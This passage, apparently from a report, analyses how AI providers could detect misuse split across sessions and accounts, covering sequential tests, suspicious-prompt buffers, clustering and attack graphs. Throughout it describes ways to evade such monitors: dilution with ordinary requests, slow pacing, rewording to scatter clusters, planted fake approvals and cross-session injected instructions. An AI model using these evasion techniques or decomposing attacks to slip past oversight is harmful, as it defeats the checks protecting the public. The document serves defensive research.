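With α at 1% and β at 99%, the upper threshold is 99 and the lower one about 0.01. An account triggers an alarm when its observations are at least 99 times as probable for a harmful account as for an honest one. This is true of every run of observations that ends in an alarm, so a harmful account must be at least 99 times as likely to trigger one as an honest account. A harmful account's chance of triggering an alarm is at most 100%, so an honest account's chance is at most about 1%.

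For an AI provider, a threshold of 99 would be far too low. Seven fragments would be enough to reach it, even though the odds of misuse would still be only about 1 to 780. A provider with 10 million accounts might get 100,000 false alarms. The provider needs an upper threshold of 100,000 to wait for even odds.

As with separate signs of misuse, multiplying the ratios works only if the observations are independent among honest accounts and among harmful ones, and requests from one account rarely are. If the monitor counted every version as new evidence, a developer who revised one login page 17 times would reach even odds of misuse. Multiplying can also understate the evidence. Many honest people ask for a login page in a bank's style, and many draft emails for a bank, but few do both for the same bank.

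### Catching network scanners

Security researchers have used Wald's test to catch port scans, in which someone tries many machines to find one worth attacking. Scanners don't know which machines exist, so most of their attempts fail. Jung, Paxson and colleagues assumed in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004) that 80% of an honest visitor's connections succeed but only 20% of a scanner's. A failed connection is then four times as likely from a scanner as from an honest visitor, and a successful one is four times as likely from an honest visitor. Four failures in a row give a ratio of 256, which passes the threshold of 99.

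They replayed a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories and compared the test with two detectors that count connections. Bro, as the laboratories had set it up, flagged a visitor who tried 20 different machines, counting only failed attempts for common services. Snort flagged anyone who contacted five machines within 60 seconds. These are the results for the larger laboratory:

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
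|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners caught (of 121) | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Average machines tried before the alarm | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |
| Suspected scanners caught (of 692) | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Harmless visitors flagged (of 2,811) | 30 | 0 | 57 |

The known scanners are the ones Bro had already found, so its perfect score on them means little. The 659 suspected scanners are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers labelled visitors as suspects when most of their connections failed, which is what the test measures. They admit that the argument is nearly circular. The test's speed in detecting known scanners is more convincing.

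Of the 30 false alarms, 29 came from web crawlers, which index websites, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many people. Proxies pose the same problem as the resellers of AI accounts, because the activity of many users appears under one address.

The test counts attempts regardless of the time between them, so going slowly doesn't help a scanner as long as the detector keeps a record of the earlier attempts. But it treats each address separately, and Jung and colleagues say it would be hard to adapt to a scan divided among many addresses. They suggest combining addresses that have moved partway towards the alarm threshold, which is close to what a provider would do with linked accounts.

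An earlier system, SPICE (Staniford and colleagues, 2000), was designed to detect very slow scans, including ones from several addresses. It scores each packet (a small unit of network traffic) by how unusual its addresses and ports are. It collects packets over days or weeks and then searches for groups that belong together, which takes much more computing than the sequential test. An AI provider could likewise score every request, which takes little computing, and run the more demanding search only on the unusual ones. However, a scanner's packets are often unusual because they go to machines that nobody else contacts, whereas asking an AI for a login page is not unusual.

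### Ordinary requests dilute the evidence

Most requests on most accounts are ordinary, and each ordinary request is slight evidence that the account is honest. If each one multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.95, about 14 of them cancel one fragment, since 0.95¹⁴ is roughly 0.49. This is called dilution. If an account has ten ordinary requests for every fragment, it takes 64 fragments instead of 17 to reach even odds, and with 14 or more per fragment, the odds never rise overall. An actor can dilute the evidence on purpose by adding ordinary requests, or by accident by using the same account for their job.

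If the provider ignores ordinary requests because anyone can send them, the score can only go up, and busy honest users will eventually reach any threshold. A developer who makes one fragment-like request in every hundred would reach even odds after 1,700 requests.

A compromise is to let ordinary requests lower the score, but never below its starting point. The statistician E. S. Page proposed such a rule in 1954, now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), to detect when a process has changed. The floor prevents a long history of honest use from hiding a new harmful project. Without it, 1,000 ordinary requests would cancel out 74 fragments of a harmful project, so an old account would be very useful to someone who steals it. Wald's test has a similar problem, because monitoring stops once an account's score reaches the lower threshold. The floor doesn't help when fragments and ordinary requests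 keep arriving together.

### How long to remember

A detector with a fixed time window, such as Snort's 60 seconds, discards older events, so an actor can evade any such window by working slowly enough. For example, a 30-day window never contains two fragments from an actor who sends one every five weeks.

Letting evidence fade gradually avoids the sharp cut-off but also has a limit. Suppose that an actor sends one fragment a week and nothing else. Each fragment is worth one doubling of the odds at first and loses half of its remaining value after every half-life:

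| Half-life of the evidence | Weekly fragments needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| No fading | 17 |
| 90 days | 39 |
| 30 days | Never; the odds level off near 1 to 1,000 |

With a 30-day half-life, old evidence eventually decays as fast as new evidence arrives, and the total stops growing. The choice of half-life therefore determines how slow an activity can be and still be detected.

A running score takes almost no space, but a provider that keeps only the score can't revise it after linking two accounts or improving its classifier, and can't show a reviewer the reasons for an alarm. To do either, it would need to keep the requests themselves. If 10 million accounts each send 20 requests a day of 1,000 tokens, a year's history comes to 73 trillion tokens. A large company could store that in about 300 terabytes, but having a capable model reread it regularly would be very expensive.

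A monitor with unlimited memory also adds up small mistakes. An honest security trainer might send requests that each look 5% more typical of a harmful project than of an honest one. No single request would concern a reviewer, but the monitor multiplies the odds of a harmful project by 1.05 each time, and after 236 requests the odds are even. At one request per working day, this takes about a year.

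### Keeping the 30 most suspicious prompts

A provider can also keep the most suspicious activity on record instead of the most recent. Brown and colleagues tested this in their 2025 work on covert misuse, using fragments of biology questions that guarded models refuse. They chose the 50 questions in their benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, from 4,800 candidates because weak models got them wrong and strong models willing to answer them agreed on the answers.

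The researchers simulated harmful and harmless users, each with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. The harmful users sent such fragments mixed with harmless prompts, while the harmless users sent only sub-questions of questions that leading models readily answer. Because the harmless users also asked about technical subjects, the test is harder than finding questions about bioweapons among requests for recipes.

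The simplest stateful monitor tested was a rolling window, in which a model reads a user's most recent prompts. It worked well when half of a harmful user's prompts were harmful, but failed when the user added enough ordinary ones to push the harmful ones out of the window. If one prompt in 100 is a fragment and the fragments fall at random, a window of 30 prompts has only about a 4% chance of containing at least two.

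Their alternative was a buffer that holds each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they are:

1. A small classifier, trained on fragments like those in the test, scores every new prompt.
2. The prompt enters the buffer if it scores higher than one of the 30 already there, and the lowest-scoring prompt drops out.
3. A model reads the whole buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and judges whether the user is harmful.
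4. If so, the provider refuses the user's further requests.

How much this helped depended on the model that read the buffer. With Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users, where guessing would score 0.5. With the much smaller Llama Guard, which the researchers had trained on fragments, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. They think stronger models reason better about many prompts together. The buffer needs just one extra model call per request, so it adds fairly little overhead.

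An AUC of 0.86 is still far below what a provider needs. If the scores of harmless and harmful users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUC must flag about 6% of harmless users to catch half of the harmful ones. With 100 harmful accounts among 10 million, it would flag about 630,000 accounts to find 50 harmful ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a monitor for AI agents, as similar evidence that ranking cases well doesn't guarantee usable first alerts when false alarms have to be rare.

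Brown and colleagues also report precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases. For single prompts, precision fell from 16% when one prompt in ten was harmful to 0.3% when one in 1,000 was. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19% at every level of dilution. The single-prompt figures appear to count flagged prompts, while the buffer's appear to count flagged users, so the comparison probably makes the buffer look better than it is. But the buffer did serve its purpose of staying precise as the proportion of ordinary prompts grew.

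The buffer works only if fragments look more suspicious than most ordinary prompts. To stay in the buffer, a fragment has to score among the top 30 of 400 prompts. The trained classifier ranked a random fragment above a random harmless prompt 76% of the time, so a typical fragment would rank about 95th and many would drop out. The buffer therefore loses the best-disguised fragments, which a provider most needs to keep. The test also gave each user one stable account, so it doesn't show what happens when an actor uses several.

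### Reading everything or remembering a little

The rolling window failed partly because the model could read only about 30 prompts at once. Many newer models can read a million tokens, so a provider could give such a model a user's entire history. Azarafrooz tested this in April 2026 with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 26 attack scenarios and 28 benign ones, each spread over many sessions. Every scenario involves an AI agent with a defined job and rules, such as a customer-support agent that must not reveal internal systems.

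Half of the benign scenarios are ordinary work, and the other half are honest work that looks like an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals that ends with a request for one more.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways: by reading each session separately, by reading the full log of all sessions at once, and by reading a memory with room for the 50 most surprising items. To make the attacks harder to detect, Azarafrooz then had Claude Opus 4.7 reword the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged. Opus had up to six tries to make each session look harmless alone while keeping the links, file names and other details that tied the attack together. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

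| What the model read | Attacks caught (of 26) | Caught after rewording | False alarms on ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms on attack-like honest work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A 50-item memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model that read the full log did surprisingly badly. The rewording was meant to fool only the per-session judge, but the full-log reader also caught ten fewer attacks. It caught five of the 12 attacks that the per-session judge now missed, but missed six that the judge still caught from a single session. In those six, a few suspicious sessions were mixed with many that looked like authorised work, and the model apparently took the whole log for routine. No log filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so dilution remains a problem even when the whole log fits.

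The 50-item memory caught seven reworded attacks that the full log missed, and missed one that the full log caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Acting on an alarm from either of the other two readers would also have caught 19 attacks, but with at least nine false alarms on the 14 honest scenarios that resemble attacks, compared with three for the memory.

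It isn't clear why the memory helped. Azarafrooz argues that it removes the harmless bulk of the messages before the model reads anything. But the attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages each, so a 50-item memory could hold them all if each message takes one place. The benefit may instead come from merging similar messages, ranking the surprising ones first, or the different instructions the model received with the memory. Isak and Dressman's experiments with *Magnet* gave a contrary result on bounded memory.

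Azarafrooz calls the figures directional because most of the differences are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The data are synthetic, and the judge, the other two readers and the rewriter were all Claude models working from first-draft instructions. For most attacks, a detection counted as a catch even if it came too late to prevent harm. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, and the paper mentions separate tests of a commercial product that ranks items for such a memory. This gives Azarafrooz a commercial reason to favour the winning design, although the published comparison used a different ranker and anyone can download the scenarios.

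The benchmark also includes attacks on the monitor. Messages that look harmless in separate sessions can form an instruction to the reviewing model when joined into one log. In other scenarios, the attacker claims in a final session that everything before it was an authorised drill. The monitor can't check this claim from the conversation, so withdrawing its alarm counts as a miss.

### Do simple thresholds work as well?

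A running total may be unnecessary if a single step reveals the problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential tests with a much simpler rule that raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses a fixed threshold. The comparison used solutions to maths problems, where the monitor should notice a mistake, and conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers.

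On the maths problems, the simple rule caught roughly as many wrong solutions as the sequential tests, but earlier, about halfway through the solution. One sequential test caught the largest share of harmful cases in multi-turn conversations, while the simple rule caught the largest share in single exchanges. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset, but with Llama Guard they caught less than 80% in another.

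Security researchers had earlier favoured sequential tests. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, reported that methods based on these tests had significant advantages over fixed thresholds. The two results are compatible, because each connection a worm makes is only weak evidence, whereas a single false step can invalidate a whole proof.

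Distributed misuse is more like the worm than the proof. If each fragment is only twice as likely to come from a harmful project as from a harmless one, any threshold that a single fragment can cross will also flag many honest users. A fixed threshold could still work if the score took the user's history into account. In the multi-turn conversations, Llama Guard read everything up to the current turn before giving its score, so it had already combined the evidence before the simple rule was applied. A provider could do the same with a user's buffer or memory, though producing a good score would then be the hard part.

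Schirmer and colleagues also show how to set the threshold so that the false positive rate stays below a chosen limit on average. The provider needs n harmless cases that it has checked, and it picks the most sensitive threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × (share of these cases flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 harmless cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. The method works only if future cases resemble the checked ones, which is doubtful over months because Khilar found that real traffic changes considerably from week to week. The method also needs a lot of data when harmful accounts are rare. For a limit of one false alarm per 100,000 honest accounts, the provider would need the full histories of at least 99,999 accounts it knows to be honest, and the threshold could not flag any of them.

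## Finding related requests across users by their content

A running score can combine evidence from several accounts only after the provider has linked them. If the phisher uses a different card, device and network for each account, the provider may be able to link them only by what the requests are about. Because the fragments all serve one goal, they sometimes resemble each other more than they resemble other people's requests. But they can also look nothing alike, and people with the same job or homework send similar requests too.

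### Turning requests into points

"Make a login page" and "build a sign-in form" mean much the same but share only the word "a". To compare them, a provider can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

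The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two:

| Request | Embedding | Similarity to the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Make a login page | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Build a sign-in form | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Choose a hosting company | (−3, 4) | 0 |

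Clustering groups similar embeddings. The centre of each cluster is the average of its members. The centre of the first two requests is (3.5, 3.5), and the hosting request's similarity to that centre is only 0.14, so the request belongs in another cluster.

Researchers often cluster conversations to find out what people talk about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into 500 small clusters and merged these into 36 to 53 topics per country. Anthropic's Clio system groups Claude conversations similarly. But a plan can span several topics, so clustering can separate requests that belong together. A phisher's request for a login page will end up among thousands of other requests for login pages, far from the same person's request for hosting advice.

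### A monitor that groups requests as they arrive

The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 uses clustering to catch hacking. Hacking suits the method better than phishing does, because the steps of one attack often involve the same files, tools and software flaws. The monitor works in real time:

1. A cheap monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns each request about hacking or security into an embedding.
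3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of every current cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, along with their scores and session numbers.
5. If the new request or its cluster is suspicious enough, a stronger language model reads a summary of the cluster and the requests it has kept, starting with the most suspicious. It then decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

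Suppose a per-session monitor refuses only requests that score above 0.8, and eight accounts each send one request that scores 0.3 (the figures are invented). The monitor lets all eight through. If the requests fall into one cluster, the stronger model can read them together and may detect that they all concern the same server.

The stronger model is instructed to check first whether the evidence comes from one session or several. Attack steps that recur across sessions count as strong evidence of misuse, while repetition within one session counts for less. A mention of a software flaw or a hacking competition is not enough for a refusal. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the same instructions that the policy may block legitimate security work.

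A request that the cheap monitor finds entirely innocent adds no suspicion to its cluster, so the method depends heavily on that first score.

### Why the monitor compares requests with cluster centres

A provider with 10 million accounts that each send 20 requests a day would receive 6 billion requests in a 30-day month. If it sorted them into 100,000 clusters, comparing a new request with every cluster centre would take 100,000 comparisons. Comparing it with every request from the past month would take 60,000 times as many, and the user would have to wait for the result. The number of past requests to compare would also grow with each day of history the provider keeps.

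In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the computation needed to assign a request to a cluster and the storage both grew in line with the number of clusters. About 99% of traffic needed only the lightweight score and the comparison with the cluster centres, which caused negligible delay. The rest had to wait for the stronger model.

Search indexes can find near matches among billions of embeddings without checking them all, although they miss some. A provider could therefore search individual requests too, but it would have to store an embedding for every request. It would also need a way to add up suspicion across the matches, whereas a cluster accumulates suspicion as requests are added to it.

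A cluster's centre is an average, so it describes a large and varied cluster only roughly. Like the 30-prompt buffer, a cluster also loses requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

### Tests in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed attack campaigns with harmless conversations to simulate data-centre traffic. In the attacks, one model divided a hacking exercise into small jobs and gave each to a fresh session. This helped weak models a great deal. One weak model solved none of ten hard exercises by itself, but solved 37% of them by handing disguised jobs to GPT-5.2.

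The table shows the share of campaigns that the stateful monitor and a standard per-session monitor each caught, with the false positive rate per conversation in brackets.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Standard monitor | Stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% (2.72%) | up to 87.2% (2.35% to 3.09%) |
| 100 | 55% (1.47%) | 65.8% (1.47%) |
| 100, with a more sensitive threshold | 85.0% (9.01%) | 85.0% (4.30%) |

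The last row is the most useful for a provider that wants to catch most campaigns, because the stateful monitor disturbs fewer than half as many honest users for the same recall. It also detects campaigns sooner, which matters because the later steps in hacking usually do the most damage. At its more sensitive setting, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns.

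The stateful monitor's lead in recall shrinks from up to 12 percentage points to 11 between the first two rows. Brown and colleagues report that the lead narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. This is probably because more harmless requests then fall into each cluster, and some look suspicious enough to displace real fragments.

### How far the tests are from real traffic

A false positive rate of 1.47% means that 14,700 of every million harmless conversations are wrongly refused. If there are 100 harmless conversations for every attack, that million comes with 10,000 attacks. Even if the monitor flagged all of them, only about 40% of the flagged conversations would be attacks. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack, the million would come with ten, and at most one in 1,471 flagged conversations would be an attack.

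Nobody has published the real ratio, but it is probably far more extreme than 100 to 1. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each had one conversation a week, a ratio of 100 to 1 would mean about 10 million attack conversations a week. By comparison, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a whole year. The true number of malicious accounts is higher, because the study left out banned accounts with too little detail and couldn't include attackers who weren't caught. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries it doesn't serve.

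One internal review comes closer to a measured rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found a setting had disabled its filters, then had a model reread the chats for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is one unexplained flag per 2.1 million chats, though contractors at work are not typical users and the review covered biology rather than hacking.

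A provider can raise the share of attacks in the traffic it monitors by filtering that traffic first, and Brown and colleagues say their monitor works best on filtered traffic. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern security and that these include all the attacks. Filtering for them would turn one attack in 100,000 conversations into one in 1,000, which is still ten times rarer than in the harder test. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1.47%, there would be about 147 false alarms for every million conversations before filtering. The rate would probably rise, because honest security work looks more like an attack than other conversations do.

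### Two months of deliberate attacks

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see the suspicion scores and each request's cluster, which real attackers normally can't. They made more than 100,000 attack attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

They exposed two main weaknesses. First, superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consider a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster too long and caused many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and sorts the remaining requests by how suspicious they are before the stronger model reads them.

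Isak and Dressman also found that duplicates can lower the recall of a monitor with limited memory. The monitor they tested picks a user's 20 most suspicious messages by comparing embeddings with descriptions of known attacks. Its recall stayed between 59% and 71% when they repeated one session's messages up to 15 times, but fell to about 44% at 20 and 25 repeats, presumably because the copies filled all 20 places.

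Some attackers tried to mislead the stronger model by planting fake approvals and classifier results in their requests. The monitor caught 82% of these sessions. It also caught many ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), which Brown and colleagues hadn't expected. People developing a jailbreak try many variants and often reuse them after switching accounts, so the variants collect in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

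This is encouraging for catching actors who repeat themselves, but Brown and colleagues concede that someone who works very hard to disguise the task can still hide evidence and complete part of it.

### Requests that share a goal but no words

Someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets might ask about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photographs for online listings, and resale sites. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why ordinary embeddings aren't enough. The four requests are about different subjects, so a clustering system would probably put them into four clusters. Honest projects also involve requests about different subjects. For example, someone building a robot might ask about batteries, motors and sensors.

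Liao and colleagues took a small embedding model with 22 million parameters and trained it to place requests by goal. Their training data came from about 2,100 tasks, each already divided into fragments. At each step, the model receives two fragments from each of 256 tasks. Training increases the similarity between fragments of the same task and reduces it between fragments of different ones. In simplified form, the penalty for one fragment is

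penalty = −log (e^(s/τ) for its partner / sum of e^(s/τ) for its partner and all the others)

where s is the cosine similarity and τ is a small number that makes the closest matches count most. In an invented example with τ = 0.1, a fragment has a similarity of 0.5 to its partner and 0.6 to one unrelated fragment. The fraction is then 0.27 and the penalty 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.7 and 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the penalty drops to 0.05.

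The researchers then took 334 new tasks, half of them harmful, with 2,005 fragments in total. They reworded every fragment and used each one to search for the others from the same task. The trained retriever placed 65% of them among its first ten results, compared with 53% for the same model without the extra training and 59% for the best of three general models with about 27 times as many parameters. Training on the right kind of similarity therefore helped more than using a larger model.

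In the next test, a language model read a fragment together with the ones the retriever had found, and judged whether the underlying task was harmful. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, more context helped considerably:

| What the judge read with each fragment | Harmful fragments caught |
|---|---|
| One retrieved fragment | 49.5% |
| Three retrieved fragments | 66.0% |
| Five retrieved fragments | 76.5% |
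| Five fragments known to be from the same task | 77.5% |

Given five fragments from the untrained retriever, the judge caught 68.9% of harmful fragments. The last row shows that better retrieval would have added little at this point, because the judge missed more than a fifth of harmful fragments even when all five accompanying fragments were the right ones.

When given five retrieved fragments, the same judge wrongly flagged 9% of harmless fragments. A more cautious judge, Qwen3-14B, reduced this to 3.5% but caught only 58.5% of harmful fragments. Both false-positive rates are far too high for a monitor that refuses requests automatically. More than half of the fragments in the test were harmful.

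### Similar requests with other goals

Liao and colleagues also hid the fragments among 50,000 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured how often a fragment's closest match came from the same task. They then added fragments from 24 other tasks, five fragments that closely resembled the one being matched but served another goal, or both.

| Added to the 50,000 requests | Trained retriever | Four general retrievers |
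|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 84.8% to 89.3% |
| Fragments of 24 other tasks | 91.0% | 81.9% to 88.3% |
| Five look-alikes per fragment | 77.2% | 68.5% to 73.0% |
| Both | 77.2% | 67.9% to 72.7% |

The 50,000 ordinary requests had little effect on retrieval because few of them resembled the fragments. Five look-alikes made it much worse. Liao and colleagues chose these with the trained retriever, so they were the requests it was most likely to confuse with the fragments, but it still found the best first match more often than the other retrievers did.

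The trained retriever's lead is less clear in the first five results, which the judge reads. With the look-alikes added, it found 61% of the related fragments there, while Harrier, one of the larger general models, found 63%. Harrier's figures may be unreliable, though, because its recall over the first ten results rises when the look-alikes are added, which shouldn't be possible.

Retrieval was less accurate for harmful tasks than the overall averages. With both kinds of distraction, the five retrievers found a correct first match for 88.0% to 95.7% of harmless fragments but only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful ones. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the harmful tasks in the test set may resemble one another more than the harmless ones do. If so, a wrong match might still lead the judge to the right verdict, but the provider would be linking unrelated users.

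Real traffic contains far more than five look-alikes for many fragments. A large provider may get thousands of requests for login pages in a day, and most of them will resemble the phisher's login-page request more closely than the phisher's own question about hosting does. The 77% is therefore probably too high for plans made up of very common requests. It may be more realistic for plans made up of unusual requests, which have few benign look-alikes.

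### Crowds that look like campaigns

Suppose a security course assigns 200 students the same exercise, breaking into a practice server. On the evening before the deadline, the students ask about the same server, flaw and tools from 200 accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor would count this as strong evidence of misuse, because attack steps recur across many sessions. Its instructions make some allowance for competitions and exercises, but many of the attacks in the researchers' own tests were also competition exercises, so a student's requests could be identical to a test attacker's.

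A provider might be able to distinguish a split campaign from students working on the same exercise by checking whether the accounts in a cluster ask for complementary parts of a task or repeat each other. In a split campaign, each account asks for a different part, whereas many students will ask about the entire exercise. But some students ask only about the step they are stuck on, and a cautious actor could have each account ask for parts it doesn't need.

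Software can also make different users' requests look alike, because an app built on a model may send the same instructions for every customer. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies WildChat, leaves out conversations from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. It also redraws its charts without "templated" conversations.

Repetition can also be a warning sign. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt used to copy Claude, which asks it to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. Any consultancy might send that prompt, but Anthropic looks for huge volumes of such prompts with repetitive structures, concentrated on the few abilities most valuable for training another model.

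Within hours of a software flaw being published, thousands of administrators may ask what it does, whether it affects them and how to fix it. A few attackers will ask the same questions. Google's researchers found agents that turned new security patches into working attacks, and Anthropic notes that attackers can also build on public reports of flaws. If five of the 5,000 people asking about a flaw plan to exploit it, a provider that refused the whole cluster would also turn away the other 4,995, most of whom are trying to protect their systems.

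Anthropic's rules for its Fable 5 model count installing patches and fixing known flaws as benign, but say the classifiers should block requests to write an exploit. This separates most administrators from most attackers, but professional testers also write exploits to check their clients' systems. Anthropic says the difference between these testers and attackers is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the request can't establish. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for verification if the classifiers interrupt their work.

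### When the fragments come from strangers

A monitor that groups requests by content may judge one person partly by what strangers have asked. In their tests, Liao and colleagues tell the judge that all the fragments come from one larger task, though it can answer that they are unrelated and should then label them harmless. If the retriever finds one person's login page, another's email to bank customers and a third person's question about cheap hosting, the judge may mistake them for parts of a phishing plan because they fit together. Liao and colleagues warn that their method may block honest users in this way, and they present it as a tool for monitoring and sorting cases, not a complete defence.

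A provider could instead use a content match as a reason to look for other links. If one unrelated pair of accounts in a billion matches by coincidence, comparing every pair among 10 million accounts would produce about 50,000 wrong links. A suspicious cluster of 1,000 accounts has only 499,500 pairs, so the same coincidence would produce a wrong link in about one such cluster in 2,000. Even a weak key becomes more useful within a cluster. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares a network address, the provider should expect about 50 wrong links, which a reviewer can check.

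These estimates assume that coincidences are no more common inside a cluster than elsewhere, which is false for a class of students on one university network. The phisher's accounts also have to be in the same cluster. If the login page, the email and the hosting question were in three different clusters, the provider would have to compare accounts across clusters and know roughly which kinds of request go together.

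## Reconstructing a plan from its fragments

To compare accounts across clusters, a provider has to know which kinds of request go together, and it can learn this from a written plan of an attack. Phishing, for example, needs a page, an email and somewhere to host the page, so a provider with that plan can search for all three parts even though they look nothing alike. Security researchers have described network intrusions in this way since the late 1990s.

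### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a diagram showing which steps of an attack make others possible. Each step has effects, and conditions that must hold before it can work. For example, an intruder can log in to a machine without a password only if it trusts the machine they are connecting from, and logging in gives them a user's access rights. One step leads to another when the first step's effects meet one of the second's conditions.

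Drawing these graphs by hand becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues automated the process with a model checker, a program that normally searches a model of a system for one sequence of events that ends in a forbidden state. They changed it to return every such sequence. Their work is reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004). In one test, the program took about five seconds on a network with two target machines and four kinds of attack step. With two more machines, four more kinds of step and some further weaknesses, it took two hours, and the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections.

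A finished graph shows where a defender can stop the attack. A set of steps is "critical" if every route to the intruder's goal uses at least one of them. In Sun and colleagues' theorem, the provider stops a whole project by blocking one indispensable part, which is a critical set with one member. If the phisher can also arrange hosting without the AI system, the graph has a route around the hosting requests, so refusing them no longer stops the project.

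Sheyner's graphs show everything an intruder could do, but an investigator wants to know what somebody has done. Ning, Cui and Reeves, also in 2002, used conditions and effects to work this out from alerts. An expert writes down the conditions and possible effects of each kind of alert. One alert "prepares for" another if it ended before the other began and one of its effects matches one of the other's conditions. For instance, a scan that finds a vulnerable service prepares for a later attack on that service on the same machine. Unlike correlation by similarity, this method, called causal correlation, can join alerts that have little in common.

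Cui (2002) found in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences* that false alerts were significantly rarer among alerts linked to others. This makes sense, because a false alert is unlikely to match the prerequisites of a later one.

### Finding a missing step

The phishing project makes a small graph:

| Step | Needs | Creates |
|---|---|---|
| Make the page | – | A fake login page |
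| Arrange hosting | – | Somewhere to put a page |
| Put the page online | The page and the hosting | A working web address |
| Write the email | – | A message in the company's name |
| Add the link and send | The message and the web address | Employees on the fake page |

Suppose the provider has linked the phisher's first two accounts. On Monday the first account asked for the page, and on Thursday the second pasted in a draft email with a working link to it. The link works only if the page is hosted somewhere, but neither account has asked about hosting. The provider can infer that somebody had arranged it by Thursday, and search for earlier requests about hosting. This would bring up the phisher's third account, along with thousands of strangers who also wanted hosting.

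In *Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary Alert Correlation Methods*, Ning, Xu and colleagues tested this kind of inference on network alerts. Their program takes two chains of alerts that seem related, for example because both concern the same machine, and looks up which known attacks could connect them. It then discards attacks whose addresses are inconsistent with the alerts, since an attack on one machine can't explain what happened on another. It also discards attacks that the raw traffic records rule out, such as a break-in by file transfer when nobody transferred a file to the machine during the gap between the two chains.

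The researchers tested the program on a recording of a staged attack after deleting every alert about the actual break-ins, which broke the chain. The program correctly proposed the three missing break-ins, but it also proposed several attacks that never took place. One of these, an attack on a web server, passed both checks. Merging guesses that could refer to the same attack reduced their number from about 300 to 16.

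An AI provider's logs can rule out much less than a network's traffic records can. Even if the logs contain no sign that a phisher arranged hosting, the phisher may have done it on another company's website or years ago.

### Following cause and effect inside a computer

A graph made from alerts has a gap wherever a detector missed something. An operating system can instead record every time a program starts another program, reads a file or opens a connection. These records form a provenance graph, which shows where each file and running program came from. If a browser downloads a program from a website and that program later runs and opens a confidential document, the graph has an unbroken chain from the website to the document.

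Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, built a detector on such graphs:

1. Sixteen rules pick out events that could belong to an attack, such as running a file that came from an untrusted address. The rules draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
2. Most rules for later stages match only if information has flowed from an earlier suspicious event.
3. HOLMES ignores matches that also occurred during four days of normal use, unless the program moves more data than it did then.
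4. It sorts the remaining events into seven stages, from the first break-in to covering one's tracks, and scores the chain.

Each stage gets a number S for its most severe event, from 2 (low) to 10 (critical), or 1 if nothing happened. Later stages count for slightly more:

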